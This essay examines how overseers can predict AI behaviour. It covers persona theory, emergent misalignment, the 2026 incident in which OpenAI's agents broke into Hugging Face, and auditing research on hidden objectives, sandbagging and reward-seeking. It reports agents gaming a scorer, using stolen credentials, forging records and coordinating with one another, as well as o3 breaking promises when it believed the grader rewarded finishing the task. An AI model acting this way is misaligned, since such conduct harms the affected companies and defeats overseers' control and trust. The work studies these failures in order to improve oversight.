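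A defender of the account can reply that a villainous answer to a user is evidence about the assistant's character, while a villain in a story is not, because that villain isn't the assistant. This follows fairly naturally from the rule. But Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which adding text about badly behaved AI systems to the first stage of training made the resulting assistant behave worse. The defender then has to add that the network connects the assistant with stories about AI but mostly not with stories about human villains. That is plausible, but would be more convincing if someone had predicted it.

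*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. Its researchers fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked the resulting models about themselves. The datasets produced different kinds of character, and whether a model's description of itself could be trusted depended on the dataset. The account fits a villain whether or not it admits to being one, so to predict which kind will appear, an observer would need to know more about each dataset than that it is harmful.

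A fairer test would repeat the team's survey with a new set of training examples and ask half the participants to apply the rule. Everyone would write down what they expect the model to do before anyone trains it. If the participants who applied the rule were clearly more accurate, there would be some reason to trust it for making predictions.

### Contradictions and nonsense strings

Models also make mistakes that no plausible character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Other models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers have found strings of near-nonsense words and symbols that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, although reading such a string would not make any sensible person more willing to help a criminal.

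Marks and colleagues reply that a character can make mistakes because of its author's limits. Someone in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. Similarly, a network that can't count the letters in a word can't write an assistant who can. The researchers suspect that the contradictory answer about 3 + 5 came from combining two ideas of the assistant, one who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps expecting a trick, and one who knows arithmetic.

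Marks and colleagues compare the nonsense strings to getting a story's author drunk, so that the character behaves differently. Researchers found the strings by searching for text that makes a reply begin with something like "Sure", and after that opening, a helpful continuation is the most natural one. This explains the rest of the reply fairly well, but not why the string produced the "Sure", which Marks and colleagues attribute to something like a software bug.

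These replies are reasonable, but a defender could use them to excuse almost any failed prediction, much as simulation theorists can always say that a predictor lacked the right feeling. Marks and colleagues limit this somewhat by stating what would count against their account, such as an assistant's words serving a purpose other than portraying the character, like passing a hidden message. They also claim only that a model's intentions will be human-like, and accept that it may not carry them out as a human would. An overseer who relies on their account therefore still has to find out separately what her agent can do.

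### Whether all the goals belong to the character

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations when it was told to maximise profits in a simulated business. If those aims belonged to the assistant character, understanding the character should be enough to predict what the model will do with other instructions. Marks and colleagues aren't sure this is enough. They describe a range of views, from the view that the network has alien goals and is only playing the character to the view that the network, like the laws of physics, has no goals.

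As an intermediate case, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it could learn to change character until it found one that held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as if it aimed to keep users talking. An overseer who understood every character perfectly would still miss this, because no character would have that aim.

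One experiment suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability problem that the model tends to prefer and a harmful request that it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply as the assistant. It wrote 88% of the time that the coin had landed on the side for the preferred task, and 1% of the time that it had landed on the other side. Across many versions of the experiment, the same network before its assistant training usually produced the two outcomes about equally often.

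Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows whether the network itself acquired preferences or the assistant's traits leaked into other voices. They expect goals to stay with the character mainly because adapting a character the network can already write is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters, as it did in programs that learned chess without copying human games. The more of this training developers add, the more likely it may be to produce aims that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the account predicted models' behaviour no less accurately after developers greatly increased such training during 2025, but they say this could change.

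### How far good character carries over

If the effects of training on one kind of bad behaviour can spread, the effects of training on good behaviour might spread too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values more often, the rate fell to about 3%.

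The rule explains part of this. Someone who passes up a chance to blackmail a colleague may be decent or just cautious, and their reasons help show which. But if training simply added up evidence about character, 10,000 refusals should have had a much larger effect.

Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, even though these looked quite unlike the test. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better on a broader set of checks. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

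They were surprised that the advice worked, so they evidently hadn't expected it to. In another experiment, they started from a prediction. They suspected that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from science fiction. If so, training it on stories about AI systems behaving well should reduce blackmail, even if the stories never mentioned it. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is better evidence for the persona account than any explanation of the insecure-code result, but it isn't an independent test, because Marks and Olah also contributed to the work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a related method, which first teaches a model the contents of its specification. This also improved how later training generalised.

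The improvement had limits. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, so its good character may have been partly tied to the name. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas much like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

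By December 2026, Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona account, was less encouraging about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues measured a few kinds of dilemma, mostly in older and smaller models, while Lindsey was judging how such training had worked more widely.

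*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how an overseer could miss the problem. It describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model's hostile answers to the standard eight questions almost disappeared. But when its instructions resembled the original coding examples, it again gave hostile answers to two of the eight.

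People also behave better in some settings than in others, but we don't expect a colleague's attitude to humanity to depend on whether a conversation looks like a programming job. An overseer who finds her agent honest in conversation should therefore test its honesty again in the kind of work it will do, with the same tools and style of instructions.

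## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the case for treating AI as alien

A model can also follow one rule and break another during the same task. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' written reasoning and messages, so the incident is a good test of the explanations people give when an AI does something alarming.

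### The test and the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the instructions specified one flaw to use in each program and warned that any other approach would fail.

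Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. On 8 July, an agent that had made no progress left a request for help in a shared system for installing software, and other agents found it. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through that system. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got it. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer or records of earlier attempts, and about 700 agents joined the attack on the company.

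Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. The agents gained nothing from this access, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flags, and they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. The company wondered whether "the attacker" had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available one without any. Nobody had directed the break-in, but it was natural to guess that somebody had, since that is usually the case.

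OpenAI blames the incident on four patterns of behaviour: cheating to obtain reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It found signs of the cheating in training. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which strengthened the behaviour.

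### Malice, ambition or fixation

A person who breaks into a company may want to hurt it. If the agents were malicious, they should have done damage even when it didn't help them pass a test, but there is little sign of this. One agent obtained a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, but held back because of the "huge ethical risks". It did go on using stolen credentials.

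METR had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89, including many of the same agents, wanted solutions or records of other attempts. METR lists seven kinds of motive, and none is a wish to do harm. METR did not have time to check the classification carefully, and written reasoning can leave out important motives. Even so, any malice would have to be very well hidden.

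There is more evidence that the agents were ambitious. Of the 100 agents, 66 mentioned a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and some stopped reasoning about their own tasks. Gizmodo's *Podcasters viral post about the Hugging Face hack sparks debate* describes a popular essay that told the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations", with two agents named Philip and Alexander. Critics accused its author of anthropomorphising the agents and shifting responsibility away from OpenAI's staff.

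If ambition explains this, the agents should have kept collecting access after it stopped helping them with the test. One of the main organisers instead seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between it and the organiser's task. Between 13 and 19 July, however, agents went on to gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. METR did not examine that period, so the agents' reasons are less clear.

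OpenAI says the break-in was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. This fixation reading implies that most of the trouble should occur in tasks the agents can't do honestly, as it did, and that next time they will target whatever might reveal how the scoring works, no matter who owns it. This prosaic explanation fits the evidence better than malice or ambition and makes more definite predictions, though the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

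The comparison to a student fixated on her exam doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, since such a student wouldn't fail on purpose to help strangers. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes this carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. The agents' fixation seems to have extended to getting one another's tasks past the scorer.

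Others saw loyalty in this. The forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* says that most of the agents "explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans". METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. It found between three and six, none of which did so. Nearly all the others apparently never raised the question. Reading their silence as a choice is projection from the human case. An employee who discovered a plot would at least wonder whether to report it, so her silence would be a choice.

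New instructions should change little if the agents had taken sides against humans, but they might change a great deal if the agents had never thought of stopping or reporting. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for customers. That is evidence against a settled hostility or loyalty, unless the models behaved better only because the new setting suggested they were being watched.

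### The email the agents did not send

Pachocki stresses that the agents kept to a rule against "social engineering" (manipulating people into giving access or information) while breaking other limits in ways that went against the spirit of their training. In the clearest case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had already broken into, and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It raised the concern that this might be social engineering and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email, and the agent obeyed.

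The veto came from an agent called 38148C. An agent with the same name had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's systems.

Suppose an overseer sees only the exchange about the email and has to predict what 38148C will do about Hugging Face. She imagines vetoing the email herself, either because the owner has a right to decide who sees the data or because it is wrong to write from a hijacked account. Both reasons count even more strongly against breaking in and taking the data, so she wrongly predicts that the agent will leave Hugging Face alone. The one action the agents called off was a polite email, which most people would probably call the mildest they considered that week.

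She would make a similar mistake about deception. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. A person who forges records to fool an examiner will usually lie to the examiner's employer too. But the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. They planned the forgeries in written reasoning that OpenAI could read.

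The agents did not always follow the rule. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic. Another requested access to a dataset through a stolen account that looked well established, because the dataset's owner was more likely to approve the request. To read the transcripts, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. The agents may also have had few opportunities to manipulate anyone.

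### People who keep one rule and break others

People are less consistent than the overseer's forecast assumes. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted their honesty in another, with correlations averaging about 0.23. Adults can be just as inconsistent. For example, an accountant who steals from her firm may never lie to a friend.

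Rules are easier to break under pressure and in the company of others, and the agents had both. One wrote that it should not harm real systems outside the test, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. A third admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". This resembles how people behaved in Milgram's obedience experiment.

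This reading can explain even the vetoed email, but it could also have explained the opposite behavior. People often find it harder to trick a particular person than to harm a faceless company. If the agents had instead emailed dozens of dataset owners and left Hugging Face's servers alone, an observer could have said that people under pressure tell small lies but avoid serious crimes. An overseer can't predict which rule an agent will keep just from knowing that people are inconsistent.

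Pachocki's explanation is that rewarding good conduct in training works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The training may have thoroughly covered the manipulation of people but hardly touched on break-ins of this kind. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so this remains a conjecture.

Experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. If pressure is the cause, agents with easy tasks and no deadline should respect every limit, and agents under enough pressure should send the email. If the agents learned the rule narrowly, they should refuse to send the email however hard the task is, and cross less familiar limits even when the task is easy. OpenAI reports that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. This fits the pressure explanation,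 but OpenAI doesn't report whether the rule about manipulating people weakened too.

She would need many runs to find out. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack, but a few called it unethical and left, although nearly all of them ran on the same model.

### Why harmful side effects seem intended

After an incident, reviewers have to say what the agents intended, and their judgement may depend on how bad the outcome was. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make money. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. When Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said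 yes. Other people heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23% of them said the chairman helped it intentionally.

The chairman wants the same thing in both stories and is equally indifferent to the side effect. Philosophers disagree about whether people judge the two cases differently by mistake or because the ordinary idea of intention includes a moral judgement. Either way, the word "intentionally" is a poor guide to what he will do next. He would have started the programme even if it had no effect on the environment, and he won't look for other ways to harm it. Reviewers from different cultures may also give intention different weight.

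OpenAI's agents caused both harmful and helpful side effects. In early July, they used an internal software service so heavily that it crashed. Their activity also exposed an unknown flaw in the service, which OpenAI reported to the company that makes it. A reviewer could easily write that the agents intentionally disrupted the service, but would be unlikely to write that they intentionally made it safer. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that they wanted either outcome. If another team reads "intentional disruption" as a description of the agents' goal, it will watch for sabotage and may miss an agent that overloads a service while searching for an answer.

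The agents chose the break-in as a means to an end, so it was not a side effect. For its consequences, reviewers could record what the agents expected and whether they would have acted the same way if the harm had not followed.

### From anthropomorphic bias to an alien mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a general case against predicting AI systems by simulating their minds in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Like the simulation theorists, he held that empathy lets people predict one another because their brains share the same machinery. Empathy is suited to predicting humans, but people keep using it when the target isn't human.

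One of his examples is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never reasoned that a creature that evolved separately would desire human women. He found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her rather than about his own mind.

Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphic bias. He argued that possible AI designs vary far more than human minds do, so we can infer very little about what an AI wants from the fact that it is intelligent. The argument applies equally to assuming that an AI resents us and assuming that it is kind, because resentment and kindness are both part of human psychology.

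Yudkowsky was writing before modern language models existed, whereas Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, is about systems that his own company had built. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, summarises it as the view that AI is best understood as something like an alien lifeform. The essay's main claim is narrower than that. It argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so developers can't assume that a model follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would. Pachocki accepts that models work with abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. He worries that in situations unlike those in training, a model that has always applied a principle correctly may apply it in a way that no person would expect.

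### Human text and strong optimisation

But today's models learn from human writing, so they are not a random draw from all possible minds. According to the persona selection model, they act as human-like characters. The agents behaved like people in many ways. They divided up the work, apologised for false alarms, appealed to fairness and pressed one another to keep promises. An observer who imagined a team of desperate hackers would have predicted much of this. If a model can learn from human text what cheating and fairness are, it might also learn how people extend a rule to a new case.

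Pachocki treats using what models learn from human text as one of the two main ways to align them. He warns that this approach is vulnerable to strong optimisation, because training a model hard towards difficult goals can distort its well-meaning reasoning, a distortion called motivated reasoning in people.

Training could teach a model to argue its way past limits without anybody wanting it to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task it can't do honestly. In 950 of them it stops at a limit and gets no reward. In the other 50 it argues that the limit doesn't apply, and 20 of those attempts succeed and are rewarded. Every rewarded attempt contains such an argument, so training makes the arguments more common, even though the model behaved well 95% of the time at first.

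The agent that copied the hidden program may be a real example of motivated reasoning. It asked itself whether copying the program was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." Pachocki thinks motivated reasoning probably also appeared in recent security incidents involving another company's model, which he doesn't name.

Motivated reasoning is familiar from people, so an overseer can easily imagine somebody who badly wants a result and finds excuses for getting it. She is more likely to misjudge the goal behind the excuses. A person usually wants money, safety or respect, while these agents were trying to satisfy a scorer that didn't work as they thought. Including that goal in her simulation should improve her forecasts, but she still won't know which principles the agent will bend, because that depends on how it generalised from its training.

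OpenAI's training records would have been a better guide. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked. The next day, another agent that needed the same file searched for it using somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Someone could have predicted from these cases, without deciding whether the agents were wicked or loyal, that agents stuck on a task would ask one another for help and try other people's credentials. OpenAI pieced much of this together only after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so its account is an explanation in hindsight, not a forecast.

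The overseer of the test-deleting agent could look up what it did in training when a task turned out to be impossible, write down what she expects it to do with another impossible task, and then run the agent on that task to check her forecast. She should make a separate prediction for each limit it might break, such as by deleting tests, using someone else's password or misleading a reviewer, because an agent that refuses to mislead the reviewer might still use the password.

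## Audit teams searching for a model's hidden objective

An overseer who looks up what an agent did in training is beginning to rely on a theory of that system instead of a theory of people. To test how well such theories work, researchers have trained models to pursue a secret objective and asked investigators to find it. The researchers know the objective, so they can check the investigators' answers.

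### The first auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and not to reveal its objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the resulting habits included putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

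Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired one. The three teams that could examine the network and search its training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This suggests that access to the network or the data matters, but only one team lacked that access, and it may have failed for other reasons.

### Where the clues came from

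Imagining the model's point of view probably did little to help the teams find the objective. A person who adds chocolate to every recipe presumably likes chocolate, and a person who asks for tips wants money. Neither guess would help an auditor predict the other habit, let alone the objective behind both. Imagination becomes useful once an auditor has found the belief that explains the behavior. An auditor who learns that the model expects its judge to reward chocolate can see why it adds some.

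The training data was a much better source. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. Researchers could repeat it many times because each new agent started without knowing the answer. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use tools that read activity inside the network. In one run, an agent used such a tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

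A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so agents may succeed less often on other models. They concluded that success depended mainly on the data search and the tools for reading the network.

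However, those tools had worked by helping auditors trace odd habits to the training documents that caused them. When Anthropic took away the training data, auditors won less than 3% of the time with the older tools and 12% to 15% of the time with a new one. The new tool uses two extra copies of the model. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

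The auditors could therefore learn something about the objective from the network itself, though more than five in six of their attempts still failed. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, and while auditors can check a quotation against the transcript, they have no such check for a motive.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than one model with one objective. It planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Each behaviour was planted in two ways and combined with two ways of training the model not to confess, making 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

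With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool raised the rate to 58%. It had another model write many text fragments, not formatted as conversation, for the target to continue. Tools for reading the network helped less, and on the models trained most thoroughly against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with them than with conversation alone.

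The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. An auditing method that works on one model may therefore fail on another with the same behaviour. The scoring was generous, because an overseer with ten hypotheses would still have to work out which one to believe.

Another approach is to train models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made each copy report its own. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the lead may be very small. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026)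 improved a similar method by also training on blends of two altered models, after which AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often.

Models' self-descriptions have so far revealed their habits better than the reasons for them. With the add-on from Shenoy and colleagues, a replica of the model that pleased reward models revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. Its self-descriptions never included the aim of getting a high score.

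### When auditors suspect innocent models

An audit can also fail by finding a hidden motive where there is none. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a human team five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform on purpose but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

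After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three that weren't underperforming. The distracting habits often made innocent results look suspicious.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models. But this training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

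Auditors do much better when a model doesn't conceal its objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. Within two hours, a researcher working with an auditing agent distinguished these models from two that weren't saboteurs. The agent's reports identified only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but left this out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

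### Goals that nobody planted

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces inside a network that reveal the subject. A goal that grew out of many kinds of training might leave no such traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that results from models with planted behaviours depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models.

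Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this problem. When they planted a behaviour after training the add-on, models reported it 22% to 26% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the original model. An unplanted goal would be more like the second case. The add-on also made the original model report many behaviours it didn't have, so an auditor would have to find a few true reports among the false ones.

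Auditors have found some problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's tool for describing network activity helped researchers find the training data responsible. But this fault was visible, so the auditors only had to explain it. When a goal wasn't planted, there is no known answer to check an audit against, so we can't tell how many such goals audits have missed.

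### Testing one goal against another

An overseer can test a hypothesis about an agent's goal without already knowing the goal. She writes down two candidate goals and looks for a situation in which they would lead to different actions. She records what she expects the agent to do under each goal, then runs it and sees which prediction was right.

Suppose the agent that deleted a failing test wanted either to repair the software or to get a high score for its work. If the score depends on the tests, both goals give it a reason to make them pass. But if the agent came to believe that its score depended only on the layout of the code, an agent that wanted a high score should work on the layout, while one that wanted to repair the software should keep working on the fault. Changing the agent's belief in this way can distinguish these two goals if the agent pursues either of them competently,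 though it can't rule out every combination of goal and planner that fits the agent's behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models try to satisfy the grader, the automatic process that scores their work, or to do what users and developers want. To distinguish between these aims, they changed what the models believed about the grader.

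The researchers fine-tuned models on invented memos, news articles and papers, about 4,600 for each belief. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred, but never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one case where a prompt said the grader's preference conflicted with users' preferences, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that.

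Their first design changed the belief about only one party at a time, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leaders must support EU law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and developers preferred single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was:

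gap = R(grader prefers double, developers prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, developers prefer double)

R is the share of programs in which the model mostly used double quotation marks. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in the programming language, so the model had no practical reason to prefer one. A positive gap means the model followed the grader, a negative gap means it followed the developers, and zero means it favoured neither.

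The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. The training had moved the gap towards users, which supports this explanation, but they offered it only after seeing the result.

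### What the method found in o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more strongly. Their choices between users, developers and EU law changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

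Based on the coding style results, the researchers predicted that beliefs about the grader would also affect honesty more in the latest snapshot than in the earliest. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
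|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early snapshot and about 68 for the late one. This matched the prediction, and a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

An overseer who saw only the late snapshot's 9% would probably think the model was fairly honest. If she imagined herself keeping a promise, she would expect the model to keep its promises when the scoring changed. With a theory that included the grader, she would have known that it might stop keeping them.

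The method also gave sensible results for two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it, and for Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15.

Nobody had planted reward-seeking in o3, so this experiment is better evidence about unplanted goals than the auditing games. But it covers one training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

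The test also cannot show why a model wants to satisfy the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid further training that would change some other goal. Both motives would produce the same behaviour while a grader is present, so telling them apart would require another test, in which the model believes that approval no longer protects it from further training.

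### Theory of machine

People who use AI have ideas about how it works, whether or not they have tested them. Psychologists call these ideas a theory of machine. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes this as people's lay theories about how human and algorithmic judgement differ. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* adds that people compare AI systems with one another. They may expect one chatbot to look up facts and another only to write fluently.

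People respond to what they learn about a system. In one study that In-Mind describes, people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT, and gave the advice less weight when ChatGPT's explanation suggested the advice might be poor. Other research found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But these studies measure how much people rely on AI, and someone can rely on it less without getting better at predicting when it will fail.

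The maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux comes closer to measuring prediction. After feedback on each problem, most participants who thought of the AI as a black box knew which kind of problem to give the AI. This suggests that people can learn a simple pattern in what an AI can do, though the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. An AI's goals are harder to learn about because overseers seldom get such feedback on its motives.

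There is little evidence on whether feedback helps people predict an AI's goals. The human team that accused innocent models had first practised on five simpler ones, where it missed only one underperforming model, and had then learned its results. It still did badly in the real game. The models there were deliberately harder, so the feedback may have helped somewhat, but the practice didn't teach the team to discount harmless oddities.

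AuditBench could provide a better test. Overseers could predict how some of its models would behave in new situations, see the correct answer after each prediction, and then make predictions about models trained with a different method. If they did better on those models than overseers who had received no feedback, they would have learned something that carries over to other training methods.

### Objections to relying on a tested theory

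A theory of one model may be out of date when the next arrives. The o3 snapshots came from a single training run, yet a theory that fitted the first would have underestimated how much the last one's honesty depended on the grader. Overseers can repeat the test on each new model, although this takes work. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot just to test coding style. But repeating the test gives overseers a current measurement, whereas an analogy with people doesn't change when the model does.

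A more serious difficulty is that models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's descriptions of the model's neural network activity suggested such awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The descriptions can be wrong, but a gap this large is a reason to doubt that models that behave well in tests will always do so outside them.

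Auditors can make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. Its tests became harder to distinguish from real use, with a realism score that rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the cheating rate didn't depend on how artificial the tests looked, though models may still have recognised many of the improved tests as tests. Fine-tuning a model to change its beliefs also avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect the change.

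Auditors still get many of their hypotheses from human life. AI auditors may do this too, since they learned from human writing. One AuditBench model's planted behaviour was to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditing agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy.

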